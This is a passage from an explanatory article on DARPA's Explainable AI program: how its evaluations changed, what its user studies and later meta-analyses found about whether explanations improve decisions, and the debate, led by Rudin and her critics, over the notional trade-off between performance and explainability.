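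The second-phase tests also changed. DARPA had planned "comparative" evaluations, with all the developer teams working on common problems set by the evaluator. Gunning and Aha instead describe "government" evaluations, on problems that the developers and the evaluator choose. According to the retrospective, DARPA made the change because exploring many approaches in many fields turned out to be more valuable than using a common set of problems. That was reasonable for a program whose systems dealt with everything from drones to cooking videos, but DARPA gave up its best chance to find out which of the three strategies for building explainable models worked best.

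Under the 2016 plan, the evaluator would also have supplied the participants and analyzed the data in the second phase. In the end, the program's researchers designed and ran the user studies. The evaluation team, by then under Eric Vorm of the Naval Research Laboratory, developed a scoring system that rated the design of each study, including its task, participants, hypothesis and analysis. The rating did not depend on whether the study found that the explanations helped.

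DARPA had also wanted fully automated tests that developers could run as often as they liked. Gunning and Aha write that such tests would be convenient but that only experiments with people can show whether an explanation works.

Correctability, the user's ability to find and fix a system's mistakes, lost prominence more gradually. In 2016 DARPA described it as the most sophisticated capability on its list. Gunning and Aha's article includes it as "extra credit" in a diagram of DARPA's initial framework but omits it from the table of measures, so the table has no measure of how well users could correct the UT Dallas system. The retrospective returns to the idea under another name, describing "advisable" systems, such as Berkeley's driving software, as key to closer work between people and AI.

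### What the program learned from its user studies

About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies. Turek divides them into 1,900 whom researchers guided through the experiment and 10,800 (85 percent) who worked through it by themselves, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. DARPA's intended user was an expert in the task, and probably few of the online workers were intelligence analysts or drone operators. The total also combines many studies with different systems and tasks, so it is a poor guide to how strong the evidence is for any one finding.

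Turek's main lessons are about when explanations help. The task has to be hard enough, because people who already know the answer gain nothing from an explanation. Explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and they are especially valuable in unusual cases. They can hurt performance if they take too much effort to interpret. Results can also change over time, which supports the psychology team's advice to measure more than once.

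These lessons are plausible, but Turek gives no effect sizes for them. The only report he cites on the same slide covers the first phase of the program. The lesson about wrong answers also depends on the user recognizing the mistake, which the radiologists in the Rutgers study often could not do.

Turek also reports that users prefer systems that explain their decisions, though this may not hold when the explanation is unwelcome. Harvard describes an experiment in which participants decided which of two unemployed borrowers should get a $10,000 loan. About 80 percent chose to see an AI's assessment of the risk, but only about 45 percent of those offered an explanation of the assessment chose to see it. Harvard attributes this to a conflict between money and fairness, saying that people avoided information that would make them face what they were choosing.

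### Whether explanations improve decisions

Later research gives the chain in the diagram only weak support. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled 33 experiments from 27 publications, all of which had people make decisions that were either right or wrong. Haag expresses the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary.

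People who saw an AI's answers with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no help. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with this help would outperform about 70 percent of those without it. But most of the benefit seems to come from the AI's answers. People who saw both answers and explanations did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who saw answers alone. The average person with explanations would therefore outperform about 54 percent of those with only answers, compared with 50 percent if explanations had no effect.

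Even this small gain may be an overestimate. It was 0.28 in the experiments with a high risk of bias but 0.05 in those with a low risk, too little to distinguish from zero. When Haag left out the high-risk experiments, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. These results show the value of Gunning and Aha's central comparison, between the same system with and without explanations. Researchers who compared an explaining system only with unaided people would have credited the explanations with the whole 0.52.

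Explanations may also fail to produce appropriate trust. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* compared people who had no AI, people who had an AI's predictions, and people who had both predictions and explanations. Predictions tended to make people more accurate, but the study found no conclusive evidence that explanations made a meaningful difference. People could tell to some extent when the AI was right or wrong, and explanations did not significantly improve this ability.

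Haag found no significant difference between explanations that highlight important features, those that give examples and those that describe what would have changed the answer. He suggests that how well an explanation fits the task may matter more than its type. This agrees with Turek's lessons, but many of the experiments compared types of explanation without considering how well they fit the task.

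An average close to zero could mean that people learn little from the explanations, or that what they learn does not help them decide. Haag's analysis cannot separate these possibilities because it leaves out experiments in which people predicted what the AI would do, the usual quick test of a mental model. It also leaves out experiments in which people saw the explanation only after the task, so it does not apply to an operator's debriefing after a mission.

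## How the article is cited, and the dispute over its trade-off chart

Researchers use Gunning and Aha's article as a reference for the whole DARPA program, including parts that took place after it was published. But in the 2021 retrospective, Gunning and colleagues describe it as an interim summary of developments at the end of 2018.

### Similar titles

At least five other documents are easy to confuse with the article. DARPA's 2016 call and a progress briefing from November 2017 share one title. Gunning also published a conference abstract in 2019 with the same title as the article, and later that year he and five co-authors published a piece on explainable AI in *Science Robotics*. The retrospective completes the set:

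| Title | Date | Authors | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) | August 2016 | DARPA | Call for proposals |
| Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) | November 2017 | Gunning | Briefing slides |
| DARPA's explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) program | March 2019 | Gunning | Conference abstract |
| DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program | Summer 2019 | Gunning and Aha | Magazine article |
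| XAI—Explainable artificial intelligence | December 2019 | Gunning, Stefik, Choi, Miller, Stumpf and Yang | Journal piece |
| DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program: A retrospective | 2021 | Gunning, Vorm, Wang and Turek | Closing account |

Gunning promised in the conference abstract that his talk would include highlights from the first evaluations, but the abstract has no results. Aha wrote a report on those evaluations with Ben Glickenhaus and Justin Karneeb of Knexus Research. Turek cites it with the date May 16, 2019, shortly before the article came out.

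The shared title makes citation counts unreliable. Paperguide, a website that collects records of papers, lists 148 citations for the abstract and, as of September 2025, 121 for the retrospective. The abstract's count is high for the summary of a talk, and some of the people citing it probably meant the article. *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (Herm, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022) partly makes the reverse mix-up by citing the article under Gunning's name alone.

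### What researchers cite it for

Herm and colleagues cite the article mainly for the trade-off between performance and explainability. They also cite it, along with another paper, for the idea that explanations should "improve the acceptance of predictions by end users". DARPA's goal, however, was appropriate trust, which can mean that users accept fewer predictions.

Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* also quotes the program's goal without the word "appropriately", as helping users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Clancey cites both the article and the retrospective for this goal, but the wording comes from the retrospective's abstract. Gunning and Aha wrote "appropriately trust", which is a more careful goal.

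The article is a sound source for the program's existence, its aims and the teams' early plans. It is not evidence that the explanations worked, because Gunning and Aha report no results from the formal evaluations. It is also weak evidence for the trade-off, which they assert without data.

### What the chart plots

The article's first figure plots learning performance against explainability for more than a dozen methods and families of methods, including neural networks, graphical models, random forests and decision trees. Deep learning ranks highest for performance and lowest for explainability, and decision trees are at the opposite end.

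Gunning and Aha call the graph "notional", meaning that it illustrates an idea rather than plotting measurements. The axes have no units, so readers cannot work out how much accuracy they would lose by choosing a decision tree. The chart also does not specify a task, even though a method that is good at recognizing faces may have no advantage at predicting loan defaults. In a second version of the chart, Gunning and Aha add the program's aim of making methods more explainable while keeping their performance high.

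Gunning and Aha stated the claim behind the chart more tentatively than DARPA had in its 2016 call. DARPA wrote that there "is" an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability, while Gunning and Aha wrote that there "seems to be" one. But they made a stronger claim about the most explainable methods, calling them "the least accurate" where DARPA had called them "less accurate".

In 2021, Gunning and colleagues wrote that the program had "assumed" a tension between performance and explainability, which they considered consistent with the research of the time. They also reported evidence that explainability can improve performance. They reasoned that training a system to produce explanations gives it extra feedback, which may help it learn a better representation of the world, though this may not hold in all cases.

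### Using explanations to correct a network

Turek's example of better performance is Guided Zoom, a Berkeley technique for distinguishing very similar things, such as variants of an aircraft. A network first proposes several labels for a picture. Guided Zoom then finds the part of the picture that supports each label and compares it with the evidence the network relied on in training. If the evidence for the top label is a poor match, the system can choose another label.

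| Pictures | Conventional network | With Guided Zoom |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% |

The gains are small in percentage points, but they amount to about 15 percent fewer errors on birds and 11 percent fewer on dogs and aircraft. But they are only indirect evidence against the chart, because no person has to read or understand anything for Guided Zoom to work, and the network inside it is as hard to understand as before. As Turek describes it, the technique also corrects predictions after the network has made them, so it does not test the retrospective's idea about extra feedback in training. Turek gives no comparison with a system that analyzes the picture a second time without using explanations, which might have achieved some of the same gain.

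Turek still showed the trade-off chart in the same July 2021 briefing. He labeled it "notional" and presented its methods as the state of the art around 2016.

### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks the trade-off is largely a myth. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she reprints the chart and objects that nobody generated it from data. She also doubts that anyone could make such a chart from data fairly. A decision-tree method from 1984 would probably lose to a deep network from 2018, but that comparison would reveal little about the best interpretable models.

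Rudin credits the chart to the 2016 call, which seems to be a mistake, since none of the call's six captioned figures appears to be this chart. The chart appears, marked "notional", on four of the slides that DARPA presented to bidders the day after the call. DARPA was therefore open about the lack of measurements, which Rudin does not mention. Her argument still holds, because DARPA states the tension as a fact in the call, and people can take a ranking from a sketch as easily as from a graph of real data.

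DARPA knew Rudin's work, since the first example of an interpretable model in its call for proposals, a list of rules for predicting strokes, comes from a paper she co-wrote. DARPA recommended such models "even if their performance is less than optimal", which reflects the assumption she disputes, that interpretable models perform less well.

Her main claim is that simple methods often do about as well as deep networks on properly prepared structured data, meaning tables whose columns are easy to interpret, such as age or income. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offenses had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

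A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is a better test of the chart than COMPAS, which, as Rudin acknowledges, experts designed without machine learning. The organizers asked entrants to build a black box that predicted credit defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well, and her own team won a prize with one.

She also argues that interpretability can raise accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more by studying what the models had learned, fixing errors in the data and trying again. This correction depended on people understanding the model, whereas in Guided Zoom it is automatic.

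### Why a simple model might exist

Rudin gives a theoretical reason to expect that accurate, interpretable models exist in many fields. The models that come close to the best available accuracy on a dataset form what she calls the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough for people to read. She thinks such sets are often large, because very different algorithms tend to get similar results on the same data.

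To find such a model, a computer can search for the one with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

where size might be the number of rules in a list. The number λ is the amount of accuracy that the designer will give up to make the model one rule shorter. With λ = 0.01, a list of three rules that gets 34 percent of cases wrong scores 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A list of ten rules that gets 32 percent wrong scores 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.42, so the computer prefers the shorter list.

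The formula also contains a trade-off, since λ sets how much accuracy to give up for a simpler model. This is consistent with Rudin's view. She accepts that removing parts of a model can make it less accurate, but argues that the lost accuracy is often close to zero if designers search well and choose their data carefully.

### The reply to Rudin

Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, think some of Rudin's reasons for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions are weak, but they do not reject her conclusion that people should use them. They cite the *Science Robotics* piece, among other works, for the trade-off.

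They point out that Rudin does not show that Rashomon sets are usually large or that large ones contain simple models. An interpretable type of model can also become too large to read, such as a decision tree with thousands of branches. Even if a good simple model exists, finding it may take too long, because finding an optimal decision tree is a very hard computational problem.

Crook and colleagues draw their strongest argument from the history of image recognition and language processing. Researchers spent decades designing features for computers to use there, with disappointing results. People recognize a face easily but cannot describe how they do it in terms of pixels. Deep networks succeeded by learning their own features. Crook and colleagues infer that some of the patterns these networks use are too complex for a simple model.

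Crook and colleagues also defend explanations of black boxes. Rudin argues that such an explanation cannot match the model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. They reply that this applies mainly to methods that look only at inputs and outputs. For methods that use a network's internals, researchers can test whether the explanation depends on what the network has learned. In one such test of saliency methods, Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backpropagation failed. Passing is only a minimum requirement, and Crook and colleagues concede that saliency maps leave out less important features, which might include evidence of bias.

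Their own proposal adds development time to the trade-off. With a fixed amount of time, a team may have to choose between accuracy and explainability, but with more time it may improve both. They ask critics to give both approaches the same resources, so that an interpretable model refined for a year is compared with a black box that someone has spent a year learning to explain.

This standard is reasonable and would make the dispute easier to test. But Crook and colleagues illustrate it with an "idealized" graph that, like DARPA's, is not based on measurements.

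### Which models users find explainable

The chart's explainability axis has a separate problem. DARPA meant explanations for users, but nobody had asked users where the methods belonged on it. In *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!*, Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021) ran a user study with five algorithms and four datasets, covering low and high stakes and two kinds of prediction. They found that the trade-off was much less gradual than people had assumed and depended on the situation.

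Members of the same team followed this with two experiments on medical data. Herm and colleagues used records of 303 heart patients, with 13 facts about each, and 3,762 brain scans, some of which showed tumors. They recruited medical students online and showed them whatever explanation each algorithm naturally provides, such as the branches of a decision tree. After the researchers removed careless responses, 100 students had rated the heart explanations and 101 the brain explanations, on a scale from 1 to 7:

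| Method | Heart: accuracy | Heart: median rating | Brain: accuracy | Brain: median rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63.4% | 4 | 44.5% | 3 |
| Decision tree | 73.9% | 6 | 58.0% | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 82.3% | 3.5 | 65.7% | 3 |
| Random forest | 77.5% | 5 | 66.0% | 4 |
| Deep network | 84.4% | 2 | 89.5% | 2 |

On the heart data, linear regression was significantly less accurate than the other methods, which did not differ significantly from each other. On the brain scans, the deep network scored 23 points higher than the next best method. The ratings formed three groups instead of a curve, with the two tree-based methods rated highest and the deep network lowest.

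Some of these results are less informative than they look. The deep network got a low rating because it came with no explanation. Participants did not see all 100 of the decision trees in the random forest, so they may have overestimated how easy the model was to understand. Linear regression did worse on the brain scans than always answering "no tumor", which would have been right 55 percent of the time, so a good explanation of that model would mostly show people why they shouldn't use it.

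In the second experiment, 98 people rated five types of explanation for the deep network that had analyzed the brain scans. The median rating was 2 with no explanation, 3 with a picture of the areas the network generally relied on, and 6 with either a highlighted reason for the particular decision or a set of similar cases. DARPA's chart has only one position for deep learning, but these ratings covered most of the scale even though the network and its accuracy stayed the same.

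Herm and colleagues measured how good the explanations seemed, not whether people understood the network or made better decisions.

The study by Herm and colleagues also shows how the chart spreads. It combines several published versions of the trade-off into one diagram and lists Rudin's paper among the sources, although she had reprinted DARPA's chart to criticize it.

### Interpretable models against black boxes

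Recent comparisons on structured data mostly support Rudin, though simplicity slightly reduces performance. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 40 datasets using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The explainable boosting machine had the best average, 0.9188. It adds up a separate curve for each variable, so people can see how each one affects the prediction. Two leading black-box methods, LightGBM and XGBoost, scored 0.9174 and 0.9168.

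The interpretable model's lead depends on 16 artificial datasets, where it did especially well. Going by the published averages, LightGBM was slightly ahead on the other 24, by about 0.909 to 0.908. Either way, the difference is too small to matter for most purposes. Two shorter models scored 0.9105 and 0.9048, so making a model very short lowered the score somewhat.

Others have found a similar pattern. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes an earlier test by Johansson and colleagues on 16 drug-research tasks, in which black boxes had only a limited advantage in accuracy. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces an interpretable neural network for tabular data that matched the black boxes on some datasets and fell slightly behind the best of them on others. On one dataset, the network did no better than logistic regression, a much simpler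 method.

Time matters too, as Crook and colleagues argued, though the evidence so far is more about computing time than researchers' time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tests 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and finds an "interpretability tax": methods that search for the shortest possible model take significantly longer to train.

Most of DARPA's teams worked with pictures, video or simulated agents, for which the evidence is different. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in image recognition. Her counterexample is a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the similarities to choose a label. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from. Because they are still deep networks, their success supports DARPA's strategy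 of deep explanation but does not show that simple models can match deep learning's accuracy on images.
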